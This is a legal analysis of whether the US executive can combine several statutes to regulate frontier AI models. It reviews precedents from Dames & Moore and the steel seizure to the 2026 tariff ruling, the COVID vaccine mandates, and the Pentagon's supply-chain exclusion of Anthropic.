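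1. Congress has let the executive question industry for the national defence, license transfers of technology to foreigners, regulate foreign transactions in an emergency, and set the terms of federal contracts.
2. These powers share a purpose, which is to protect national security.
3. Frontier models threaten that security, and part of the threat falls between the statutes because nobody in Congress foresaw such models.
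4. When Congress grants several related powers against a danger, it means the executive to be able to deal with the whole of it.
5. The executive may therefore act in the gaps, for instance by holding back a purely domestic release.

The first and third premises are sound. The second is only partly true, since Congress wrote the Procurement Act to make government purchasing economical. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, but Congress may have intended each statute's limits as much as its powers. The main statutes date from 1949, 1950, 1977 and 2018, so no single Congress voted on them together.

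Courts read related statutes together to interpret unclear words. A judge deciding whether "national defense" in the Defense Production Act (DPA) covers attacks on computer networks could reasonably look at how other security laws use similar terms, but would still have to choose a meaning that the DPA's words allow. The aggregation argument goes further, because it would give the government a power that none of the statutes contains.

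### The suspended claims against Iran

The best precedent for the argument comes from the Iranian hostage crisis. President Carter froze Iranian assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in November 1979. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, then sued Iranian bodies for about $3.4 million it said they owed for studies of a nuclear plant site. A court attached Iranian property to secure the debt. In January 1981 Iran released the hostages under an agreement that obliged the United States to end such lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal. President Reagan suspended the claims in American courts the next month.

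The government cited two statutes for suspending the claims, and Rehnquist (1981), in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, found that neither authorised it. IEEPA let the President cancel the attachments because they concerned Iranian property. It did not cover the claims, since a lawsuit to establish a debt is not a transaction in any particular property (reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). The Hostage Act of 1868 tells the President to use means short of war to free Americans whom a foreign government has wrongly imprisoned. Its wording was broad enough to cover the suspension, but Congress had passed it to deal with countries that refused to recognise the citizenship of naturalised Americans.

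The Court still upheld the suspension, by a vote of 8–1. Rehnquist said the justices could not ignore the "general tenor" of the legislation. Both statutes showed that Congress accepted wide presidential discretion in crises like this one. Presidents had also long settled citizens' claims against foreign governments by executive agreement, at least 10 times since 1952. Congress had built on this practice with a 1949 law that created a commission to distribute the money from such settlements, and it amended the law repeatedly as new settlements were made.

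Two statutes helped to support a power that neither contained, but they were not enough on their own. Rehnquist called Congress's implicit approval of the settlements "crucial", relied on the President's own power to make some agreements with foreign governments, and found no sign that Congress objected. He also said twice that the decision was narrow. A Reagan-era memorandum in the Reagan Library likewise treats the opinion as one about an uncertain area where the President and Congress both have authority and Congress had gone along with the President.

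### The steel seizure

Hours before a planned strike in April 1952, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. His lawyers did not claim that a statute authorised the seizure. According to Justice Black's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), they asked the Court to imply the power from the "aggregate" of the President's constitutional powers, namely the executive power, the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and the command of the armed forces. Black considered each in turn, found that none allowed the President to make law, and did not treat the combination as adding any authority.

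That was an aggregate of constitutional clauses, so the decision does not directly settle whether a President can add up powers from several statutes. Its treatment of the statutes is more useful. Two laws, one of them the DPA, let the President seize property if he met certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met them and complained that the DPA's procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also voted down a proposal to let the President seize strike-bound plants.

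Later courts have relied most on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson sorted presidential acts into those that Congress has authorised, those on which it has been silent, and those that conflict with its will. He put Truman's seizure in the last group because it was inconsistent with all three of Congress's policies on seizing private property. The neighbouring statutes therefore counted against Truman. On Jackson's approach, a power that almost covers the case can be evidence that Congress chose not to grant more, which is the opposite of the aggregation argument's fourth premise.

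The comparison with AI is unfavorable to the government. If officials dismissed the process that the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) sets out for identifying emerging technologies as too slow, and relied on a combination of other laws instead, they would be repeating the argument that the Defense Production Act (DPA) was too cumbersome.

### Comcast and the provisions that did not add up

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried something closer to the AI case in 2008. After subscribers discovered that Comcast was interfering with their file-sharing programs, the FCC ordered the company to disclose how it would manage its network in future. No statute expressly gave the FCC power over cable internet service, so it relied on a clause that lets it take steps "necessary in the execution of its functions" and cited a list of other provisions to show what those functions were.

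The FCC relied mainly on two statements of congressional policy, one favouring the continued development of the internet and the other favouring rapid and efficient communications at reasonable charges. Tatel (2010), in *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that such statements can help a court to interpret a power but do not grant one. He was troubled that he could think of few rules for telephone or broadcasting companies that the FCC's theory could not extend to internet providers. The FCC's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the agency might one day use the same reasoning to regulate the price of internet access. The FCC also cited provisions that arguably did give it regulatory power, but the court rejected those arguments on various substantive and procedural grounds.

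In a 1976 case, the FCC argued that the "combined force" of two Supreme Court victories over cable companies gave it power over everything cable companies did. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency had to justify each assertion of power independently, and Tatel applied that rule to Comcast.

He also explained when an agency may fill gaps in its authority. In 1982 the same court had let the FCC regulate AT&T's computer services, though the FCC had no express power over them. The regulation protected a specific power that Congress had granted, because the FCC had a duty to keep telephone rates reasonable and AT&T could otherwise have shifted the costs of its computer services onto telephone customers.

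Some AI duties could meet that test. Both the DPA and ECRA contain general clauses that let officials take further steps to carry out the Act. Commerce might use ECRA's clause to ask a developer that exports nothing how it guards its model weights, reasoning that a foreign intelligence service could steal what a licensing officer would have refused it. A court could check the link between weight security and export control because it involves only one statute, though the court might still decline to extend to export law a doctrine that judges developed for the FCC. The clause would not support a hold on domestic release meant to stop Americans from misusing a model, because that hold would not protect any export control.

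### Whether Congress has acquiesced on AI

Reagan won because he was settling a dispute with a foreign government, in a way Presidents had used for decades and Congress had helped to administer. Truman lost because he was regulating a domestic industry by a method Congress had rejected, and the FCC lost because it could not connect its order to any power it held. A President who held back a domestic AI release would need to show a record more like Reagan's.

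Rehnquist, quoting an earlier justice, looked for a "systematic, unbroken" practice that nobody had questioned, and the record so far is thin. Developers reported to Commerce under President Biden's order for about a year before President Trump revoked it. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and members of the House questioned it in writing within a week. Voluntary testing has lasted longer, but Congress's tolerance of an agreement is poor evidence that it would accept an order, particularly when Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing requirement.

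Congress has accepted some of the tools, though. It added industry studies to section 705 in 2003, after decades of such studies, and it provided for is-informed letters in ECRA. The 2003 amendment resembles the 1949 claims law on a small scale and would support a survey of computing clusters. Neither provision indicates that Congress accepts compulsory experiments or a ban on domestic sales.

The bills now before Congress do not settle the matter. Congress has not voted down AI licensing as it voted down plant seizures in 1947, and Rehnquist warned against treating a failure to legislate as disapproval, especially in foreign policy and national security. A release hold is partly about national security, but it would restrict an American company selling to Americans. In 1952, Jackson would have given the President the widest latitude to command force against the outside world, but no such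 latitude when he turned that power inward on a lawful economic dispute.

### Loper Bright and the reading of each statute

An agency can also no longer stretch a single statute by asking a court to defer to its reading. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers the government placed on their boats. The fisheries statute provided for such payments in a few other situations but did not mention theirs. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the agency's view that it could require the payments anyway. The Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires judges to use independent judgment about what a statute means, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the rule was lawful.

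Congress sometimes leaves a choice to an agency, by telling it to define a term or by using a word such as "appropriate". The court then decides the limits of that discretion and whether the agency reasoned properly within them. Under section 705, for example, a judge would decide independently what counts as administering the DPA. If a survey of AI clusters counted, the judge would largely leave the choice of questions to Commerce.

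Discretion under one statute does not extend to another. Commerce cannot rely on the broad wording of section 705 of the Defense Production Act to show that remote use of a model is an "export" under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The claim that several statutes together imply a further power is a legal interpretation, so a court would owe it no deference.

Judges may still give weight to an agency's interpretation if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it. This works against Commerce on remote access, because in advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it treated cloud use as something other than an export. It could be of only limited help for an official to answer that *Loper Bright* rests on the APA, which covers neither the President's own acts nor most actions under ECRA. When the Supreme Court interpreted IEEPA in 2026, in a dispute about the President's own orders, it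 did not defer to his reading.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress when the executive claims a power of vast economic or political significance. A barely plausible reading of the statute is not enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are more likely to apply the doctrine when an agency discovers an "unheralded power" in an old statute. Most proposals to regulate AI under existing law can fairly be described that way.

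*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a 2015 plan to cut carbon emissions from power stations. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had generally taken this to mean better equipment or practices at each plant. For the 2015 plan, it read "system" to include moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power across the grid. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress had not clearly given the EPA the authority to do this. The Court cited billions of dollars in compliance costs, the obscurity of the provision, and Congress's repeated refusal to enact similar programmes. That last point is in tension with Rehnquist's warning about legislative silence, and a developer would cite it if Congress failed to pass the AI bills.

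*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) addressed whether an agency can combine partial powers. A 2003 law let the Education Secretary "waive or modify" student loan rules in a national emergency, and the Biden administration used it to cancel about $430 billion of debt. The Court, again 6–3, found that "modify" allowed only modest changes and that the plan was too extensive to count as a waiver. The government argued that the two verbs together covered the plan, but the Court held that waiving some rules did not free the Secretary from the limits on modifying others. Since the Court would not combine two verbs in one sentence into a larger power, it is less likely to combine powers from four separate Acts. The Court also said that the plan's cost and novelty would have required clear authorisation in any case.

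### Learning Resources v. Trump

The most recent test was the challenge to President Trump's tariffs, which the Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump had declared one emergency over drug trafficking and another over trade deficits. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), he imposed duties of 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 per cent. Small businesses and 12 states sued. The government based its claim of authority on the words "regulate" and "importation", which Chief Justice Roberts noted are 16 words apart in the statute.

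Six justices held that those words do not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson. Many federal laws let an agency regulate something, but the government could not name one in which the power to regulate included a power to tax. None of the nine verbs listed in IEEPA refers to raising money. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so part of the statute would be unconstitutional if "regulate" included taxing.

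The government had also argued that a President who may ban imports can surely take the milder step of taxing them. The Supreme Court replied that tariffs differ from IEEPA's other powers in kind, not degree. Officials overseeing AI will be tempted by the same reasoning. A department that may bar a company from exporting its model could describe a safety test, or a short delay in domestic sales, as a smaller burden. The licensing power covers a test that informs an export decision, but delaying sales to Americans requires a different kind of power, even if it burdens the company less than an export ban would.

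The six then divided over the major questions doctrine. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied it. Roberts noted that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in the statute's half-century, and that the government linked the tariffs to a $4 trillion reduction in the deficit and trade agreements worth up to $15 trillion. He also thought the doctrine applied with particular force because taxation is a core power of Congress. Gorsuch defends the doctrine as a safeguard for the separation of powers, though Barrett regards it as ordinary reading in context, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions* (2026).

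Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result from the text alone and wrote that the case needed "no major-questions thumb on the interpretive scales", according to the Congressional Research Service. Jackson would also have consulted the committee reports behind IEEPA. Gorsuch thought the group inconsistent because Kagan and Sotomayor had read broad statutes generously in earlier dissents, including in *West Virginia*. If he is right, a developer challenging an AI duty could not count on those two justices' votes when the statute's wording came reasonably close to authorizing it.

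### The dissent on foreign affairs

Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports and that Congress knew this when it passed IEEPA. He also thought the major questions doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs, where Congress often means to give the President substantial authority and flexibility. Thomas went further in a separate dissent. According to Gorsuch, Thomas would let Congress delegate most of its powers to the President without limit.

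Roberts answered that such flexibility could not apply to tariffs because the President has no peacetime tariff power of his own, and he left open whether it might apply to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". He also refused to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine, noting that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in effect, including the one Carter declared over Iran. Arnold & Porter concludes that companies can now bring major questions challenges to sanctions and export restrictions. Companies can make that argument, but the firm overstates it by calling the rejection of an emergency exception a holding. Only three justices supported this part of the opinion, so it does not bind lower courts.

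The doctrine therefore threatens some AI duties more than others. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito had all joined the majorities in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, so as of the February decision six justices accepted the doctrine for domestic regulation, but only three had applied it to a power with a large foreign element. The doctrine would probably apply to a hold on releasing a model in the United States but not to limits on sending model weights to China. Calling the hold part of export policy would raise the question of what was being exported.

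The government also cited *Dames & Moore* in the tariff case. The Supreme Court called that decision "exceedingly narrow" and listed the places where Rehnquist had said so. It added that the case, if anything, showed the importance of reading IEEPA's text closely, since the Court held in 1981 that IEEPA did not authorise the suspension of claims. *Dames & Moore* is the best precedent for an administration that wants to fill gaps in AI law by combining statutes, but it now offers much less support.

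### Judging one duty or the whole scheme

Each duty in a composite scheme may be modest even though the scheme as a whole transforms an industry. The outcome could then depend on whether a court assesses each duty separately or the whole scheme, a question that none of these decisions had to resolve.

The government would want the court to consider each duty separately. A company sues over a specific order under a specific statute, and courts generally refuse to review an entire programme at once. Commerce expected its 2024 reporting rule to take 5,000 hours a year. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $500,000, or one hundred-thousandth of the nearly $50 billion at stake in a 2021 case about a national ban on evictions. A court would be very unlikely to call the rule a major question on its own. It would also be strange if a lawful reporting rule became unlawful six months later because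 a different department had added a contract clause.

A developer would reply that courts consider how much power the executive claims, not only how it has used that power so far. Tatel asked what the FCC could do next if it won. Roberts weighed a claim to impose tariffs of any size on any product, and he counted the drug tariffs and the trade tariffs together although they rested on separate emergencies. If courts considered only one piece at a time, an administration could carry out a policy too large for any statute by dividing it into pieces small enough for courts to uphold. The policy is also politically significant, since members of Congress are now arguing over whether to adopt it. The weakness in this reply is that all of Trump's tariffs rested on the same words in the same Act, so adding up their effects helped to show how much power the government was reading into those words.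 The AI policy rests on several statutes, and the cost of a contract clause does not help a court interpret section 705.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) offers some guidance, although it concerned the Constitution and not the major questions doctrine. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service in poor and rural areas. Challengers argued that Congress had given the FCC too much freedom to set the payments, and that the FCC had handed too much of the work to a private company. The federal appeals court in New Orleans found the combination unconstitutional, without deciding whether either delegation was unlawful by itself. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3. Writing for the majority, Kagan found both delegations lawful and held that combining them did not make them unconstitutional.

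She did not rule out every argument from combination. In 2010 the Court had struck down an arrangement in which two layers of officials were each protected from dismissal, because the second layer of protection worsened the first layer's limit on the President. The two complaints about the telephone fund, that an agency was making law and that private people were exercising government power, did not compound each other in that way.

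The same test applies to both sides of the AI argument. The DPA's power to collect information does not enlarge the power to license exports, so the government cannot combine them to claim authority over domestic releases. A developer likewise cannot turn an inexpensive reporting duty into a major question by listing the burdens that other statutes impose on it. The developer has a stronger argument if the duties depend on each other. Suppose Commerce collected test results under section 705, contracting officers refused to buy from any company with a poor result, and export officials denied that company licences until it delayed its domestic launch. The reporting duty would then be the first step of a licensing system, and a court would have good reason to judge it as part of that system.

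## One policy under several statutes: vaccine mandates, tariffs and the exclusion of Anthropic

Courts have recently judged three policies that the executive based on several statutes. President Biden used four laws to get American workers vaccinated against COVID-19. After courts struck down the tariffs President Trump had imposed under one law, he turned to three others. The Pentagon used two laws to exclude Anthropic as a supplier. Each case shows how much of a policy remains when a court rejects the government's use of one statute, although none of the policies required a company to test a product.

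### Four vaccine mandates

On 9 September 2021 Biden announced vaccination requirements that he said would cover about 100 million people, or two-thirds of American workers. No statute gave him a general power to require vaccination, so his officials used a different law for each group of employers.

| Mandate | Workers covered | Main statute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers with at least 100 staff | about 84 million | Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 | Supreme Court blocked it, 6–3 |
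| Health facilities funded by Medicare or Medicaid | about 10 million | Social Security Act | Supreme Court allowed it, 5–4 |
| Federal contractors | staff of companies that employ about a fifth of the workforce | Procurement Act | Three appeals courts ruled against it and one for it |
| Federal civilian employees | over 2 million | 5 U.S.C. 7301 | A Texas judge blocked it |

Some workers fell under more than one mandate, so the figures overlap.

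The largest mandate came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which told large employers to require staff to either get vaccinated or test weekly and wear a mask. OSHA used a power, invoked only nine times before, to issue emergency standards without the usual public comment when workers face "grave danger" from harmful agents or new hazards. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (January 2022), the Supreme Court held that the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers workplace hazards, whereas people also catch the virus at home, at school and at sports events. The rule exempted people who worked only outdoors, but OSHA estimated that only 9 per cent of landscapers and groundskeepers would qualify. The Court added that OSHA could still regulate places with a special risk, such as laboratories that handle the virus or unusually crowded workplaces.

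On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court allowed the vaccine mandate for health workers. The law on hospitals lets the Health Secretary set the conditions he finds necessary for the "health and safety" of patients. The government had long used such conditions to make hospitals control infections, and the majority thought a rule to stop staff infecting patients easily fit the statute's wording.

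Justice Thomas, joined by three colleagues, objected to how the government had combined separate statutes to support the mandate. The mandate covered many kinds of facility, from hospitals to home infusion suppliers, and each kind had its own statute. Five of the 15 statutes did not mention health and safety, and others mentioned it only when defining a kind of facility, such as a hospital. Thomas called the collection a "hodgepodge" and complained that the majority treated "these scattered provisions as a singular (and unqualified) delegation".

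The majority replied that the five kinds of facility whose statutes lacked the wording employed less than 3 per cent of the workers, and that those statutes could be read to incorporate it from the others. It saw no reason to let these few facilities decide the outcome for the rest.

An administration defending a composite scheme would cite that reply, since no other recent Supreme Court decision comes as close to approving a rule assembled from scattered provisions. But it would not help much, because 10 of the 15 provisions already contained the same power over the same subject, and the majority only extended it to a few minor, related provisions. A combination of the Defense Production Act, export law and purchasing law would have to produce a power that none of them contains.

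Three justices would have allowed both mandates and four would have blocked both. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh decided the outcome by reading the statutes differently. At the hearing on the OSHA rule, Roberts had remarked that the government seemed to be "going agency by agency". The Fifth Circuit had earlier cited a message, reposted by Biden's chief of staff, that called the OSHA rule the "ultimate work-around". Roberts knew that the mandates served one policy, but he still voted to allow only the one that its statute adequately supported.

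The contractor mandate depended on the President's power over purchasing. The Eleventh, Fifth and Sixth Circuits ruled against it between August 2022 and January 2023. The Fifth Circuit worried that the same theory would let a President order contractors' employees to lose weight, since healthier people miss fewer days of work. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). It applied the nexus test and held that the major questions doctrine does not cover the President's own acts. Biden revoked the mandate the next month, and the Ninth Circuit then vacated its decision as moot, which left no appellate ruling in the mandate's favour.

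For federal employees, Biden relied on a statute that lets the President regulate their "conduct". Judge Jeffrey Brown in Texas blocked that mandate eight days after the Supreme Court's OSHA ruling, which he cited as proof that vaccination was not a matter of workplace regulation. The Supreme Court had interpreted a different law, about private employers, so the government lost under one statute partly because it had lost under another. The full Fifth Circuit kept Brown's order in place, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision in December 2023 because Biden had by then revoked this mandate too. More than nine in ten federal employees had received at least one dose before Brown ruled, so the mandate had already had most of its effect.

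From late January 2022, the health-care mandate was the only one of the four that the government could enforce nationwide. It covered about a tenth of the 100 million people in Biden's announcement, but vaccinating these workers arguably mattered most because their patients were the people most likely to die of Covid-19.

### Replacing the emergency tariffs

Trump's tariffs fared better after their first defeat. When the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, Justice Kavanaugh wrote in dissent that the ruling might not constrain Presidents much, because other statutes could justify most of the same tariffs after a few more procedural steps.

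Trump announced a replacement surcharge that day, 20 February 2026. It set a rate of 10 per cent on most imports from 24 February, under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 was the only quick substitute because it requires no investigation. But the surcharge could not exceed 15 per cent, and it would end after 150 days, in July, unless Congress extended it by law. It also normally had to apply to all countries alike, so the President could no longer single out Chinese goods for a far higher rate, as he had under the emergency law.

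Section 122 also requires a serious international payments problem, such as a large balance-of-payments deficit. The balance of payments includes investment as well as trade, so a country can import far more than it exports without a payments deficit if foreigners invest enough money in it. In 2025, while defending the emergency tariffs, the Justice Department had told an appeals court that section 122 had no obvious application to those tariffs because trade deficits are "conceptually distinct" from balance-of-payments deficits. That made the requirement harder to meet when the government switched to section 122, because importers could quote the department's own argument against it.

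Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President restrict imports of a product, with no maximum tariff rate or expiry date, if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten to impair national security. The statute defines security broadly and, in the text reproduced by FindLaw, requires officials to consider how foreign competition affects the welfare of individual domestic industries. But the process can be slow, since Commerce has up to 270 days to report and the President then has 90 days to decide. Commerce opened its first steel investigation under Trump on 19 April 2017, and the tariffs took effect about 11 months later, on 23 March 2018. Each finding also covers only particular products, so a President who wanted to tax all imports would need many findings.

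Courts have generally sided with the government on section 232. In 1976 the Supreme Court let President Ford use it to charge licence fees on imported oil. Steel importers later argued that the section gave the President so much discretion that Congress had handed over its own power to make law. The Federal Circuit rejected that argument in *American Inst. for Int'l Steel v. United States* (2020) because the 1976 decision had already settled the question.

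Section 301 of the 1974 Act targets countries rather than products. Before imposing tariffs, the US Trade Representative must investigate a foreign government's practice, find that it is unfair and burdens American commerce, and consult that government. This usually takes up to a year. The tariffs lapse after four years unless an industry that benefits asks to keep them. In *HMTX Industries v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit upheld the large tariffs on Chinese goods that Trump had added under this section in his first term.

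An administration can use these three laws to rebuild much of a tariff policy, with the surcharge in place while the slower investigations run. But it loses the freedom to set any rate on any country whenever it chooses. Courts do not need to accept that the three laws together grant some broader power, because each one expressly authorises import duties or restrictions.

### Two exclusions of Anthropic

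Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over contract terms. The Pentagon had used the company's Claude models under a special government usage policy, but in September 2025 it insisted on having them for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Claude could still support weapons development and offensive cyber operations.

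On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's term. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump and Hegseth announced the break on social media, and on 3 March Hegseth made a formal determination under two statutes.

One was 10 U.S.C. 3252, a defence procurement law that Just Security describes as a tailored tool for protecting the military's most sensitive systems. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), specifically 41 U.S.C. 4713, which any agency head can use to keep risky information technology out of government systems. Their definitions of a supply chain risk differ in two important places:

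- Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system.
- Section 4713 covers the same risk from "any person". It adds the extraction of data to the list of acts and ends the list with "otherwise manipulate" where section 3252 has "otherwise subvert". The act must serve to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how a product works.

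FASCSA normally requires several steps before an agency can exclude a supplier. The agency's acquisition and information chiefs must jointly recommend action, as the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* sets out. The agency must notify the supplier and let it respond, and the agency head must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". In an urgent case the head can act first and hear the supplier afterwards, as Hegseth did. The Pentagon's information chief gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

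Anthropic had to litigate in two courts because Congress sends FASCSA cases directly to the D.C. Circuit. It went before Judge Rita Lin in California to challenge the section 3252 designation and Trump's order that all agencies stop using its products.

### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on every claim except the claim that Trump had exceeded his own authority. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) opens by listing what the officials had done, including banning defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business "unrelated to the military". It describes the record supporting those measures as "slim".

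On the statute, she found that a supplier who openly enforces a contract term in good faith is not an adversary engaged in sabotage or subversion. She also found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's speech and rested on an "empty invocation of national security", words quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA, a trade association, had filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. case.)

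By then the government was defending less than Hegseth had announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that its lawyers told Lin the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or as a tool for writing software for a Pentagon system. The parallel FASCSA order barred contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. By the government's own account, then, section 3252, the law it lost under, had given it less power to restrict contractors than FASCSA, which was still before the other court.

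### The meaning of "manipulate"

On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao.

Anthropic argued that Congress passed FASCSA to guard against hostile states and other bad actors, so a company must intend harm to be a supply chain risk. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" to include skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to include refusing permission. Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the majority reasoned, it arranges the product's design so as to deny the user a function, and its motive does not matter under the statute. Katsas accepted that the company acted "with noble intentions", as RedState reports, but he thought that manipulation by Anthropic was a certainty, not merely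 a risk.

He could reach this result without calling Lin, the California judge, wrong about her statute, because section 3252 is worded differently. It refers to an "adversary" who "subverts" a system, which sounds hostile, while the statute before him covers manipulation by "any person." He agreed that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point alone. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", as judges commonly do when a general phrase ends a list. On that reading, Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and Anthropic had hidden nothing. She also warned, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that a contractor must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated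 a national security threat".

Both readings have textual support. Congress attached "maliciously" to one verb and left it off "manipulate", which favours Katsas's reading. But if any skilful arrangement of a product counts as manipulation, the rest of the list is almost redundant, because nobody can introduce an unwanted function without arranging the product. National Law Review points out that the majority's definition would cover a software company that can send out updates or cut off a customer for not paying. The government would still have to show necessity and the lack of a milder remedy, but those findings are a safeguard only if judges examine them closely.

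The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* supports the majority's result on the practical ground that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is true of a missile battery that depends on a model with unpredictable refusals. But the risk is a better reason to let the Pentagon buy from someone else, which nobody in the case disputed, than to think Congress would have called the vendor a supply chain risk.

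### Evidence, notice and speech

The court decided for itself what "manipulate" means, as *Loper Bright* requires. It gave Hegseth more leeway on the facts, referring to "more deference" on questions that involve national security assessments.

It relied on three kinds of evidence. Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. And a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure how the model would perform. Press reports that Anthropic put into the record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Katsas concluded from this evidence that Hegseth could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage".

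The record had weaknesses. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model once it was in use. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A court that deferred less to the department might have asked whether the Pentagon could decline the updates.

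Hegseth also had to show that no milder measure would be enough. Anthropic argued that he could have ended its contract without calling it a threat. The majority doubted that Anthropic had been harmed, since its reported valuation had risen to more than $900 billion after the exclusion. It also thought that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have carried the same stigma. It accepted Hegseth's preference for a complete break over the delay and expense of reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

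The due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly explained the exclusion and then given Anthropic a fair chance to contest it. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic objects that the majority excused the missing advance notice on the ground that a response from the company "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. If that excuse is sufficient, the notice requirement protects only suppliers whose response might have changed the agency head's decision.

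The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion is a serious penalty, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a $200 million contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. Hegseth's post of 27 February attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", but Katsas thought the post was mainly about access to the models.

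Differences in statutory wording cannot reconcile this with the California ruling, because the same First Amendment applies in both courts. Part of the explanation may be that the judges reviewed different measures. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but it is a much weaker explanation for forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude in its unrelated commercial work, one of the measures before Lin. Even so, the two courts examined the same officials' actions in the same week and largely the same statements, and disagreed about why the officials acted.

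### What remains of the exclusion

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On 18 November, the government answered that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

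The full court seldom rehears cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this one. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panels that had sided with the executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as ongoing in mid-November. A grant of rehearing would normally vacate the panel's judgment but would not by itself lift the exclusion. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict.

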